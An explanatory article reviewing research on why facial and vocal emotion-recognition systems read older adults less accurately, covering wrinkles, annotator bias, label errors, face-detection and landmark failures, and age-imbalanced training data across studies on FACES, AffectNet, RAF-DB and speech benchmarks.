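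Ko and colleagues conclude that older adults use more facial muscles when making expressions, but this is doubtful because the older group also scored higher on the neutral face, when nobody was supposed to be moving. Software that infers raised cheeks from creases beside the eyes will give a higher score to anyone with permanent creases there. The researchers also kept the highest value from any frame of each video, so a single bad estimate could set the score. The software may also be less reliable on older faces, because *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* reports that FaceReader detected action units slightly better in younger people.

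Studies that used human coders suggest instead that the age difference in expressiveness depends on whether the expression is posed. In one that Fölster and colleagues review, 20 older adults did worse than 62 younger ones at following muscle-by-muscle instructions for making an expression. When the same participants relived emotional memories, the two groups' faces were about equally expressive. Two other studies, of reactions to pain and to film clips, found no age difference, and another with 80 people in each group found the older people more expressive. Posed photographs, including those in FACES, therefore probably exaggerate how weak older people's everyday expressions are.

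Older and younger people can express an emotion equally strongly but in different ways. In a study of 30 women, older women showed sadness mainly by lowering the head, while younger women also lowered their brows. A system that examines only the cropped face could miss the lowered head. Nobody knows whether such habits come with age or belong to a generation, because the studies compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for decades. If they belong to a generation, recordings of older adults from the 1980s may be a poor guide to how older adults express emotion now.

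### Do they feel differently?

A faint expression might also be an accurate sign of a faint emotion. Older people tend to notice and remember pleasant information more than unpleasant information, which psychologists call the positivity effect. The usual explanation is socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that people who see their remaining time as short care more about feeling well now than about gathering information for later. If this priority also makes older people less angry or better at calming themselves, their faces should show less anger, and a system that reports less anger would be right.

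Freudenberg and colleagues cite surveys in which older people report fewer negative emotions and more control over their feelings. But in most of the studies that Fölster and colleagues list, older and younger people who relived memories or watched emotional films reported similar feelings. The 60 people whom Adams and colleagues photographed also reported similar levels of positive and negative emotion in both age groups. Both findings could be true, because general surveys measure how often people feel bad, while the experiments measure how bad they feel once something has upset them. Older people may encounter or seek out fewer upsetting situations but react much like anyone else when one occurs.

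The data a developer needs depends on whether older faces are harder to read because of how they look at rest, how they move or what the person feels. More photographs of older people could teach a network to discount permanent folds in the skin. They would help less if older people posed expressions badly for the camera. Photographs labelled by strangers, however many there were, would not show whether a person who looks calm feels calm.

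### Parkinson's disease and dementia

Nearly all of these experiments had healthy participants. Ko and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with Alzheimer's disease, a depressive disorder or a major illness. But some likely users of these systems have illnesses that alter facial expressions.

Parkinson's disease makes facial movements smaller, slower and less frequent, a symptom called hypomimia or facial masking. The person may feel as much as before, but other people often read the still face as sad, bored or cold. Spontaneous expressions are usually affected more than deliberate ones, because the two depend partly on different brain pathways and Parkinson's mainly damages the circuits behind automatic movement. Someone who can still smile on request may hardly smile at a joke, so a test that uses only posed expressions would miss the problem.

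Dementia has less uniform effects. Apathy, a common symptom, can make the face less expressive, while a loss of restraint can make expressions stronger or ill-suited to the situation. As a person loses language, carers rely more on the face for signs of pain and distress, and the person often cannot correct a mistaken reading.

### Who labels the faces?

Saakyan and colleagues found an age range for the annotators in only nine of 130 datasets. Adults aged 20 to 40 appeared most often, but the average range was 21 to 57, so some older annotators took part. Most annotators are probably young, given how laboratories recruit, but too few datasets report ages to prove it.

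Young annotators would be a particular problem for older faces if people read their own age group best. This own-age advantage is well established for remembering faces, and some findings support it for reading emotions. In *No smile like another* (Riediger, Studtmann and colleagues, 2014), younger and older adults watched 80 videos of smiles and judged whether the smiling person felt good, bad or neither. The younger viewers were more accurate overall, but their lead was smaller when the smiling person was old, and older viewers identified the feelings behind older people's smiles better than those behind younger people's.

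Fölster and colleagues found, however, that most studies of expressions showed no own-age advantage (better reading of faces of one's own age), or one confined to particular emotions. In Riediger and colleagues' 2011 experiment, older faces lowered scores for intended happiness and anger less among older raters than among younger raters. The pattern reversed for sadness, with older raters seeing especially little of it in sad older faces. Older raters never outperformed young raters, even on faces of their own age. In *Emotion Processing in Late Adulthood*, Meinhardt-Injac, Altvater-Mackensen and colleagues (2025) found that both age groups rated emotions on younger faces as more intense and more positive, which suggests that the cause is the face or shared attitudes rather than the viewer's age.

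Replacing young annotators with older ones could also introduce different errors. *Effects of age on the identification of emotions in facial expressions* (Gonçalves, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) combined 24 studies with 1,033 older and 1,135 younger adults. The older adults were less accurate, by about 0.6 standard deviations for anger and fear, 0.4 for sadness and surprise, and 0.2 for happiness, with no significant difference for disgust. The analysis used only young faces for at least three of the studies, so it provides little evidence about how well older people read each other.

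Gonçalves and colleagues take older adults' lower accuracy for happiness as evidence against a positivity effect in reading faces, but a bias can exist without improving accuracy. Riediger and colleagues' older raters gave lower scores for negative emotions that posers meant to show, and higher scores for happiness that posers did not mean to show. Happiness is often the only pleasant answer in these tests, and a smile makes it easy to identify, so Meinhardt-Injac and colleagues used three pleasant emotions (happy, interested, friendly) and three unpleasant ones (sad, angry, bored). Their older participants rated the unpleasant expressions as less negative than younger participants did, but the positivity effect did not appear consistently in how accurately they named the emotions. A dataset labelled only by older people might therefore understate distress.

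Middle-aged annotators would not be an obvious compromise. *The Effects of Separate Facial Areas on Emotion Recognition* (Faustmann, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2022) compared people aged 20 to 24 with people aged 40 to 65. When shown whole faces, the older group recognised happiness, sadness, anger and disgust about as well as the younger group, but was clearly worse at recognising neutral faces. Wrinkles already make neutral expressions harder to read on older people.

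Experience with an age group may matter more than the annotator's own age. In one study that Fölster and colleagues review, people who reported more contact with their own age group were worse at reading faces from the other group. This was a correlation among 56 people, but it suggests that a 30-year-old care worker might label older faces better than a 30-year-old student.

### When annotators make the same mistake

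Developers usually try to correct labelling errors by asking several people and taking the majority answer, which works when the errors are independent. If three annotators each misread one face in five at random, the majority is wrong for at most about 10% of faces. If all three misread the same fifth because those faces have deep frown lines, the majority is wrong for 20%. The annotators also agree perfectly, so the dataset gets the highest score on the usual check of label quality. Most AffectNet pictures had a single annotator, so even random errors remain.

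Labelling errors can hide a performance gap, the difference in a system's score between younger and older people. Suppose a test set has photographs of 100 calm older people, and the annotators have labelled 20 of them "sad". A system trained on labels from the same annotators calls the same 20 people sad. It scores 100%, although it is right about only 80 of them. If it is right about 90% of younger people, whose labels are correct, it appears to do 10 points better on older people but actually does 10 points worse.

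The same labels can also create a gap. A system that correctly called all 100 older people neutral would score 80%, so it would appear 10 points worse on older people than on younger ones. Random labelling errors have a similar effect if older faces are more ambiguous. If a quarter of the labels on older faces and a tenth of those on younger faces are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes scores 75% on older faces and 90% on younger ones. A developer would probably blame the system for that 15-point gap.

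Posed datasets that use the intended emotion as the label avoid annotators' mistakes but introduce a different error. If an older poser tries to show disgust but produces something closer to discomfort, a system that correctly answers "discomfort" is marked wrong, which makes the accuracy gap between age groups look too large. FACES may also make the gap look too small, because its makers selected the most typical expression from each poser and its oldest posers were 80. Which effect is stronger in FACES is unknown. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that software differs most between age groups on neutral, sad and angry faces, and Riediger and colleagues' young raters wrongly saw sadness and anger in older faces. This overlap could arise because systems learned annotators' mistakes, or because wrinkles misled people and software separately.

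Telling those explanations apart requires labels that do not depend on how a face looks to a stranger. The 2014 smile study used the smiling people's own reports of how they had felt, so it could count a viewer's answer as wrong even if most viewers shared it. Saakyan and colleagues found only 14 datasets known to use people's ratings of their own emotions, and seven of those also used outside annotators. Self-reports have limits too, since people may forget or conceal what they felt, and some people with advanced dementia cannot give them at all.

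## How much worse do systems read older faces, and is missing data the cause?

Most measurements of the performance gap use the posed photographs in FACES, which records people's age groups and labels each photograph with the expression the person was meant to show. For *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), Kim, Bryant and colleagues ran these photographs through four commercial services: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound. They counted the emotion to which a service gave the highest confidence value as its answer. They tested the services in 2019 and the updated versions a year later. All four did best on young adults (19 to 31) and worst on older adults (69 to 80), for whom none averaged more than 68% accuracy. Differences between men and women did not explain the gap.

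Kim and colleagues compare this with human judges, who reportedly identified at least 95% of the expressions correctly. That comparison is probably too harsh. In the ratings that come with FACES, 154 people picked the intended expression 76% of the time for older faces and 85% for young ones, so the best service was at least 8 points behind people on older faces, but not the 27 points that the 95% figure implies. The results also describe products as they were six years ago, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its Face service. Newer tests on FACES have mostly used open models. Researchers know what data those models learned from, so they can also look for causes.

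### Three networks trained on AffectNet

Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained three networks on 257,168 AffectNet images: MobileNetV3, with about 5.5 million parameters, and Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, with about 88 million each. They trained each network five times on different portions of the data, giving rare emotions extra weight, and then tested it on FACES, a set of studio photographs of three age groups. The table shows the macro-averaged F1 scores, which leave out surprise because FACES does not include it.

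| Network | Under 18 | 18–59 | 60 and over | Drop from 18–59 to 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.778 | 0.831 | 0.733 | 0.098 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.744 | 0.826 | 0.754 | 0.073 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.753 | 0.092 |

The networks scored 7 to 10 points lower on people over 60 than on younger adults, and the large networks had about the same gap as the small one. The networks also scored lower on children, and Swin Transformer did slightly worse on children than on older people.

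Performance dropped most on neutral faces. All three networks often labelled neutral older faces angry or sad, a mistake they made less often with younger adults. With children, they tended instead to label sad and angry faces neutral. They also confused sadness with disgust much more often in older faces than in younger ones.

To look for reasons, the researchers made saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of a picture affects a network's answer. Much the same areas mattered for neutral, sad and angry faces (the forehead, eyes and corners of the mouth), so permanent lines there could push a calm face towards the wrong label. For disgust, the nose and mouth mattered most, and older people have deeper folds around both. These explanations are plausible but untested, because saliency maps can't show whether wrinkles are the reason.

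Fear was the exception. Its F1 scores rose with age because the networks confused it with surprise less often. Part of this rise may come from the choice of test pictures. The photographs of children and younger adults include surprised faces, and each one that a network labels as fearful lowers the F1 score for fear. The photographs of older adults include no surprised faces, so this mistake could not occur there.

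Only the older group's test pictures came entirely from FACES, so the overall drop of 7 to 10 points combines the effect of age with any difference in difficulty between FACES and the other datasets.

### Five published models on the same photographs

Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, avoids this problem by comparing age groups within FACES. Wang tested five published models, without further training, on the same crops of all 2,052 photographs. Two were versions of QCS and two were versions of POSTER++, with one of each trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. The fifth was NLA, a smaller model trained on RAF-DB.

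All five models were less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points, and their accuracy on middle-aged people fell in between. The best model dropped from 92.0% to 78.2% and the weakest from 61.5% to 46.8%. Each gap is uncertain by about four or five points either way, because each age group has fewer than 60 people. Models trained on AffectNet were 15 to 17 points more accurate on older faces than the same designs trained on RAF-DB, but their age gaps were about as large.

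The mistakes behind the averages are very different. The table shows how accuracy changed from young to older faces, in percentage points, for Wang's two groups of models and for the human raters. The raters could not choose "surprise", so Wang ignored that answer from the models too.

| Intended expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
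| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| All | −11.7 | −16.3 | −8.6 |

The AffectNet models labelled 62% of older people's neutral faces sad or angry. They misread 56% of even those that at least nine in ten human raters had identified correctly. The RAF-DB models read neutral faces almost equally well at every age but missed much of older people's fear, disgust and anger. Mistaking calm older people for sad ones therefore seems to be a problem with AffectNet-trained models in particular, and a developer who switched to RAF-DB would get fewer false alarms but miss more distress.

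Wang also checked calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. For the three RAF-DB models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10–0.20 on young faces to 0.18–0.33 on older ones. For the AffectNet models, it was at most 0.06 at every age. An operator who discards low-confidence answers would therefore catch fewer of the RAF-DB models' mistakes on older people.

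### Errors before the software assigns an emotion

Some errors happen earlier, when the software finds the face and places its landmarks. Wang's detector found every face in FACES, as one would expect with evenly lit studio portraits. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson tested detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on worse pictures. They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and digital noise, to 66,662 images at five strengths each, producing about five million pictures. They counted an error whenever a detector found a different number of faces in the damaged picture than in the original.

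All three services made statistically significantly more errors with pictures of older people in each of the four datasets. In one dataset, the odds of an error were 31% higher for people aged 60 or over than for the youngest group, children under three. If the error rate were 10% for the children, it would be about 12.7% for the older group. The difference is modest, but it would add to any later misreading of the expression. A camera in a dim bedroom also produces pictures more like the damaged ones than like those in FACES. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three academic detectors and again found that older people were at a disadvantage.

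Landmarks cause more trouble, at least for people with dementia. In 2019, a group led by Babak Taati found that software placed landmarks less accurately on older people with dementia than on healthy older people. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, extended the test to seven programs and side views. Their main test used 688 frontal pictures of 86 older people, 42 of whom had dementia and lived in long-term care. Some pictures showed the person at rest, and the others came from an examination in which a physiotherapist helped the person move to find painful areas. The researchers marked the correct positions by hand and counted a picture as a success if the program's error was within 5% of the face's diagonal.

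The programs succeeded on 72% to 92% of pictures of healthy people but only 51% to 72% of pictures of people with dementia. Every program did worse on people with dementia, by 8 to 22 percentage points, and the difference was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than at the jaw and brows. Pain shows largely around the eyes, nose and mouth, so these errors matter most for people who are least able to say they are in pain. The study does not measure the effect of age, since everyone in it was old.

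Asgarian and colleagues conclude that training on more pictures, including pictures of these patients, improves accuracy for both groups but does not reduce the gap. In their figures, however, one program's gap fell from 20 points to 6 after further training, while another's grew from 8 to 12. A shortage of suitable pictures may therefore explain much of the gap for some programs and little of it for others.

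### When people are not posing

Fewer studies have tested older people's spontaneous expressions, and their results are mixed. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* ran AffectNet-trained networks on recordings of 78 people talking to a virtual coach. The networks agreed well with the annotators on happiness, but they often predicted "sadness" when the annotators had chosen "neutral". AffectNet-trained networks make a similar mistake on FACES.

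The study cannot show that age was the reason, because it had no younger comparison group, and these networks might label a quiet, listening face as sad at any age. The annotators also used different labels (neutral, happy, pensive and surprised), so every "sadness" label from a network counted as a disagreement, even if the person did look sad.

*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* reports a smaller gap. The researchers applied painful heat to the legs of 40 volunteers, filmed their faces, and compared the action units that FaceReader 7 detected with those that trained coders had marked. Precision was significantly lower for the older half, but recall and F1 did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the "older" volunteers were 40 to 65, with an average age of 52, so the result provides little evidence about people in their seventies or eighties. FaceReader also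 missed almost two-thirds of the coded movements across all ages, which left less room for it to do worse on the older group.

ElderReact is a collection of older people reacting to videos, and EmoReact is a similar collection of children's reactions. According to Gaya-Morey and colleagues, a 2021 study found that training on EmoReact improved a network's results on ElderReact, but training on ElderReact did not improve its results on EmoReact. The children's data helped even though the faces were of a different age, perhaps because the similar situations in the two collections mattered more than the ages of the people in them.

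In one study, models that combined words, voice and face matched annotators' ratings better for older adults than for young ones. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, used existing recordings of older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, doing memory and attention exercises with an on-screen assistant that a person secretly controlled. They repeated the procedure with 52 young adults with an average age of 21.

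The researchers suggest that the older participants expressed more because they were more engaged, and this group reported more interest and less fatigue in questionnaires. The result is weak evidence about faces, since the words were the most useful input for the young adults and the face was usually the least useful. It does show that older people are not always harder for software to read.

### How an average hides a group

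Developers can overlook even a large gap if they report one score for everyone. Suppose 5% of the people in a test are older adults, and the system is right for 65% of them and 85% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 65% = 84%, so the 20-point gap lowers the score by only one point. Few researchers check for such gaps. In a review cited by Wang, only six of 31 deep-learning studies of older people's expressions examined how age affected performance.

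Training also uses averages, because the program adjusts its weights after each batch of examples to reduce the average error. Each image has the same influence unless the developers change that. If older people appear in 5% of the images, an adjustment that helps them will still make the average worse if it does slightly more harm in total to everyone else, so training will avoid it. This can hurt older people when the same weights don't suit both groups.

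For example, imagine software that measures only the crease between the brows, on a scale from 0 to 10, and calls a face angry if the crease is deeper than some cut-off. Young people have a crease of 1 when calm and 4 when angry, and older people have a crease of 4 when calm and 7 when angry. The training data has 950 young and 50 older people, with half of each group calm and half angry. With a cut-off of 3, the software misreads only the 25 calm older people and is right 97.5% of the time. With a cut-off of 5, it reads every older person correctly but misreads 475 angry young people. Training will settle on 3, even though the software then misreads half of the older people.

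In this example, the same crease means different things at different ages, and more data alone would not solve the problem. If half of the 1,000 people were older, the software would misread 250 of them with either cut-off. It would also need to be given the person's age or infer it from other parts of the picture.

The problem is easier to fix if older faces look different but the same expressions show the same emotions. A wide-eyed, open-mouthed face probably shows surprise at any age, but drooping eyelids and deep folds may give it a combination of features that never occurred in training, so the network's answer is little better than a guess. More training pictures of older people would help, because only examples would be missing.

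Wang's results suggest that both problems exist. In one experiment, a program located 68 points on each face, and Wang measured how far they had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph. Wang then trained a simple classifier, rather than an emotion network, to tell five emotions apart from these movements. When trained on young faces, it was 75.9% accurate on older ones, about three percentage points below a version trained on older faces. The same movements therefore indicate much the same emotions at both ages, except perhaps for sadness, where the average movement differed more. The resting face does differ with age, and a network that sees a single photograph has no neutral picture for comparison.

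### Is missing data the cause?

Part of the gap comes from the faces themselves. Human raters scored 8.6 points lower on older faces, and the drop was about the same for raters of every age. The movement-based classifier had a similar gap of 8.3 points, even when it trained and tested within one age group. Still, Wang concludes that most of the gap lies in the models. This is clear for neutral faces in the AffectNet models and for fear in the RAF-DB models, though less clear overall, since the human drop of 8.6 points is not far below the AffectNet models' 11.7. However, the models and the people mostly struggled with different photographs. How hard people found a picture explained 29% of the AffectNet models' age effect on neutral faces, and almost none of the RAF-DB models' effect on anger, disgust and fear.

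Wang also ruled out several technical causes. The gap stayed between 12 and 14 points however tightly Wang cropped the pictures, and it remained after adjustments for lighting and exposure. Fainter expressions did not fully explain the gap, because the models misread older faces more often even when the face had changed by a similar amount from its neutral state. The gaps for the three RAF-DB models, which ranged from 12 to 83 million weights, differed by at most 1.5 points.

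Wang next ran the most direct test of the missing-data explanation. Wang kept each network's learned features fixed and trained only a new final layer, which turns those features into emotion scores. One version was trained on 36 young people in FACES, one on 36 older people, and one on 18 of each. Wang then tested all three on people who were not in the training photographs. Each version was trained on the same number of people, so only their age could explain a difference.

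When the final layer was trained only on young people, it was 11 to 21 points less accurate on older faces than on young ones. When it was trained only on older people, the difference nearly disappeared. For one RAF-DB model, accuracy on older faces rose from 73.7% to 87.4%. Training on the mixed group of 36 people produced 76% to 94% of the improvement. This shows that a lack of older faces in training is enough to cause a large gap, and that the existing features contain most of what a system needs to read posed older faces, even though they came from networks trained mainly on celebrities and pictures from the web.

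The experiment does not show how much of the published models' gap has this cause. AffectNet includes some older people, about 6% by Gao and colleagues' estimate, whereas the young-only version had none. The new final layers also learned from FACES, so they could pick up how people posed in that studio. The published models were trained only on pictures from the web, and Wang notes that this difference could also have left them poorly matched to older faces in FACES. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found some evidence that the balance of the training data matters. When they gave scarce combinations of age and emotion more weight, ConvNeXt's gap fell from 9 points to 4 without any new photographs.

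In an earlier experiment, leaving the oldest faces out of AffectNet's training data made little difference. Poyiadzi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalisation for Apparent Emotional Facial Expression Recognition across Age-Groups*, divided AffectNet into five age bands, using a program's estimates of people's ages. They trained a network on all five bands, then on four at a time, keeping the total number of training images about the same. The network was 62% accurate on the 60-to-85 band when trained with that band and 60% accurate when trained without it. Its predictions of valence and arousal were slightly better without it. Leaving out people aged 50 to 60 did more harm, lowering accuracy on the oldest band to 56%.

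The test included only 169 images of people over 60, so the drop from 62% to 60% amounts to three or four images, and a real effect of several points could have gone unnoticed. The researchers warn that the results for this group could be misleading. They also used a training method designed to stop the network's features from differing between age groups, which may have made up for the missing faces. Without such a method, a network trained without images of the oldest group was 53% accurate on that group, but the researchers did not report how ordinary training performed with those images included. Because the age estimates contain errors, some older people probably remained in the training data under a younger label.

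Fournier and colleagues' comparison of young and older adults supports the missing-data explanation more strongly. When models were trained on one age group and tested on the other, their accuracy at predicting emotion labels such as "frustrated" or "relaxed" fell to about chance, although the result for older adults was inconclusive. Models that predicted more basic judgements, such as how well the person was coping, also lost accuracy but stayed above chance. Training on both groups worked about as well as training only on the group being tested. In that setting, a system needed data from older adults to work well for them, and adding data from young adults did not help.

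Labeling errors may also affect the AffectNet results. In Poyiadzi and colleagues' test, the network trained on all ages was about as accurate on the oldest band (62%) as on people aged 18 to 30 (65%), yet AffectNet-trained models lost 12 to 14 points on FACES. Older people's expressions may be easier to recognize in AffectNet's web pictures than in posed ones. Or annotators may have seen sadness or anger in calm older faces, and the networks may have learned to do the same. AffectNet's test labels would contain the same mistake, so it would show up on FACES but not on AffectNet. Nobody has tested the labeling explanation directly, but if it is right, adding more older faces labeled by the same kind of annotators would make the mistake harder to remove.

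## Does the same problem appear in voices?

The same problem probably appears in voices, though there is less evidence for it than there is for faces. Ageing changes the voice in some of the same ways that sadness and tiredness do, and a recogniser trained only on younger adults does much worse on older speakers than one also trained on older voices. But few studies have recorded old and young people under the same conditions, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from age.

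### What ageing does to the voice

The voice starts in the larynx, where air from the lungs makes two folds of tissue open and close many times a second. *Presbylarynx Revisited* (Dursun, Altuntaş and colleagues, 2026) explains that these folds tend to thin and bow with age and may no longer close fully. Air then leaks through the gap, which can make the voice breathy and quiet. These effects vary a great deal between people. In one study of 306 older adults that it reviews, 23% of those with an age-related voice problem had a larynx that looked normal, while some people with visible changes had no voice problem.

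Speech scientists track these changes with a few measurements. Fundamental frequency is the number of times the vocal folds open and close each second, which listeners hear as pitch. Men's pitch tends to rise in old age, while women's usually falls after menopause. Jitter is the average difference in length between one cycle and the next. At 200 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, so an average difference of 0.05 milliseconds is a jitter of 1%. Shimmer is the average difference in size between one cycle and the next. Voices with high jitter or shimmer sound rough.

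*How does our voice change as we age?* (Rojas, Kefalianos and Vogel, 2020) reviewed 47 studies of healthy people over 50 and combined measurements from 1,475 participants. People in their eighties had higher pitch, more jitter and more shimmer than people in their sixties. Listeners also judged older voices to be rougher, breathier and less steady.

Another measure, the harmonics-to-noise ratio, compares the energy in the voice's regular vibration with the energy in the noise around it. In *Many Changes in Speech through Aging*, the ratio was 13.0 decibels for people under 70 and 11.3 for people over 85, so the regular part fell from about 20 times the energy of the noise to about 13 times. The same paper lists lower jitter for the over-85s, contrary to the pooled result, but the accompanying text describes an increase, so either the figures or the text is probably wrong.

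Hearing loss may explain some of the voice changes that come with age. Redenlab's *A cross-sectional study of perceptual and acoustic voice characteristics in healthy aging* measured the voices of 150 people aged 50 to 92 as they held a single vowel. Several measures predicted age, but some no longer did once the researchers accounted for hearing loss. They suggest that people who hear themselves less well lose some control over their voices. Two 80-year-olds could therefore sound quite different because one has better hearing.

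Older people also tend to speak more slowly and pause more, partly because they need more breaths and take longer to find words. Speech tempo is the number of syllables per second including pauses, while articulation rate excludes pauses. Someone who says 20 syllables in five seconds, with one second of silence, has a tempo of 4 and an articulation rate of 5. Some older voices also have a tremor, a wavering of pitch or loudness a few times a second.

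### How an older voice can pass for a sad one

Speech emotion recognisers use most of these measurements. In *Sentiment recognition of Italian elderly through domain adaptation on cross-corpus speech dataset*, Gasparini and Grossi (2022) reduced each clip to 88 numbers from a standard set called eGeMAPS. The set covers pitch, loudness, jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, along with the lengths of voiced stretches and the gaps between them, which reflect pace and pauses.

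In acted speech, sadness is usually quiet and slow, with a low, flat pitch and long pauses. Anger and joy are louder, faster and more varied. Suppose an 82-year-old woman says that her daughter's visit was lovely, in a soft, slightly hoarse voice, stopping twice for breath. Her loudness, pace and pauses resemble those of a sad young actor, so a recogniser trained on young actors may classify her speech as sad or low in arousal. It has no recording of her normal voice for comparison, just as a face model given one photograph has no neutral picture of the same person.

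Other changes could have the opposite effect. An older man's raised pitch could suggest higher arousal, and a tremor could suggest fear. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict. Wang counted how often recognisers labelled calm older faces as sad, but nobody seems to have done the same for voices.

Newer recognisers often start from the raw sound wave. One common base model, wav2vec 2.0, learns general patterns of speech from large amounts of unlabelled recordings, and developers then adjust it on a smaller set of clips with emotion labels, a step called fine-tuning. Developers don't give such a model measurements like jitter or pause length, but it can learn to use any property of the sound that correlates with the labels. It could therefore make the same mistakes, and they would be harder to trace.

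### What happens when younger and older voices train one model

The most informative experiment is in *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023). They combined six existing collections into a benchmark called BiMotion, with English and Mandarin speakers in two age groups, 20 to 59 and 60 or over. The English part has 28,200 training clips from the younger group and 1,464 from the older one, and the Mandarin part has 15,000 and 200.

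The researchers fine-tuned a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned from speech in 53 languages. They varied which clips it trained on and tested it on each group separately. The table shows weighted F1 scores out of 100, which average the scores for each emotion in proportion to the number of clips with that label.

| Training clips | English, 60+ | English, 20–59 | Mandarin, 60+ | Mandarin, 20–59 |
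|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language, other age group only | 40.4 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 14.6 |
| Same language, same age group only | 55.1 | 70.3 | 57.0 | 97.0 |
| Same language, both age groups | 67.0 | 75.5 | 59.9 | 97.0 |
| Both languages, both age groups | 68.1 | 77.2 | 52.2 | 97.4 |

For older English speakers, a model trained on younger adults scored 40, while one trained on older adults scored 55 despite having about a nineteenth as many clips. This suggests that the cues to emotion differ between the groups. But training on both raised the score to 67. Young people's clips can still teach a model things that hold at any age, such as the general difference between an angry and a neutral delivery. They also keep it from memorising the quirks of a few older speakers. The older clips then adjust what it has learned.

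The 15-point difference between 40 and 55 probably overstates the effect of age. TESS, one of the six collections, has only one older speaker, who supplied 699 of the 1,464 older English training clips and 500 of the 1,153 test clips. Over two-fifths of the test clips therefore came from a voice that was in the training data for the model trained on older speakers but not for the one trained on younger adults. The older clips also include spontaneous reactions from ElderReact, whereas the younger English clips come mostly from actors. The gain from 55 to 67 is more reliable because both of those models were trained on her voice.

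The Mandarin results are harder to interpret. The score of 97 for younger adults comes from a studio collection whose official split puts the same speakers in both the training and test sets. For older Mandarin speakers, adding younger speakers raised the score by 3 points, but adding English as well left it 5 points below where it started. Only 200 clips came from the group being tested, and the researchers suspect that the much larger amount of other data outweighed them. Language itself had a large effect. In a separate test on Cantonese, adding Mandarin clips raised the score from 45 to 52, while adding English clips lowered it to 44.

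Mixing age groups did not help in the French recordings by Fournier and colleagues. Their young adults contributed about 1,500 labelled clips, compared with 28,200 in the English part of BiMotion, so there was much less extra speech to learn from.

### Older Germans telling stories

*The INTERSPEECH 2020 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Batliner and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest at a speech conference in which entrants were asked to classify the valence and arousal of older speakers as low, medium or high. The recordings came from 87 people, 55 of them women, who each told three personal stories in German. The measure was unweighted average recall, the mean of the recall for each of the three levels, so guessing would score about 33%.

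The organisers' systems reached 49.0% for valence and 50.4% for arousal. Soğancıoğlu, Verkholyak and colleagues (2020) tested sound and words separately in *Is Everything Fine, Grandma?*. Their sound-based system scored 44.3% for valence and 48.8% for arousal. Their word-based system, which used transcripts partly translated into English, scored 63.7% for valence but 41.2% for arousal. When they combined their sound-based predictions with the organisers' predictions, the arousal score rose to 57.5%.

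In *Speech Emotion Recognition among Elderly Individuals*, Boateng and Kowatsch (2020) also got their best result from words, beating the valence baseline by 8.8%. *Applying Speech Tempo-Derived Features, BoAW and Fisher Vectors to Detect Elderly Emotion* (2020) found that measures of tempo, articulation rate and pauses improved results for both arousal and valence on the data used to develop the system.

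These scores are rough because the test set had only 87 stories, which makes a score near 50% uncertain by about ten points either way. The organisers' best arousal system scored 35.0% on the development data and 50.4% on the test data, a difference mostly due to chance. The gain in valence from using words is large enough to take seriously, but the gain in arousal may not be. The contest also had no younger speakers, so it cannot show whether age made the task hard, and spontaneous stories are difficult for these systems at any age.

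A transcript leaves out the hoarseness of an ageing voice, but a device in someone's home has to recognise the words before it can judge emotion from them. *WildElder* (2025), a collection of recordings of older Chinese speakers from online videos, shows that large speech-recognition systems still struggle with older speech, although fine-tuning on such recordings helps substantially. An emotion-recognition system that relies on words could therefore inherit an age gap from transcription.

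### Italian speakers and the trouble with isolating age

Gasparini and Grossi wanted an emotion recogniser for older Italians but had no suitable recordings, so they began with English ones. They trained a program on 85 CREMA-D actors aged 20 to 59 and tested it on the collection's six actors over 60, sorting every clip into positive, neutral or negative. The macro-averaged F1 score was 62%. Accuracy was 70%, but 68% of the clips were negative, so labelling every clip negative would have been almost as accurate.

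They then tried domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new kind of data using a small number of examples. One method gives more weight to the training clips that most resemble the new ones, and another gives less weight to clips the model keeps getting wrong. Neither improved the score for older actors, which stayed between 60% and 62%. Gasparini and Grossi point out that professional actors may not sound much like other people their age, and that only one of the six was a woman. They also report no score for younger actors the model had not heard, so readers can't tell from the 62% whether there was an age gap.

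Switching to Italian lowered the score far more. The English-trained program scored 35% on six young Italian actors, and adaptation raised this to 44%. When the researchers used clips of the same actors for both adaptation and testing, the score rose to 85%. Familiarity with the speakers added about 40 points, far more than most reported effects of age.

Grossi and Gasparini (2023) then began collecting Italian recordings for *SER_AMPEL*. In the main part, 81 older adults, with an average age of 73, talk with volunteers who used questions and music to bring up emotions. Another part has ten younger adults recorded in the same way. Neither part was labeled yet, so the researchers tested their earlier models on a third part, 120 clips of ten older voice actors dubbing films and television series.

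Macro-averaged F1 was 32% without adaptation and 36% at best. The best accuracy was 75%, the same as a program would get by answering "negative" every time. Three neutral clips determined a third of the macro average, so one or two different answers could have changed it noticeably.

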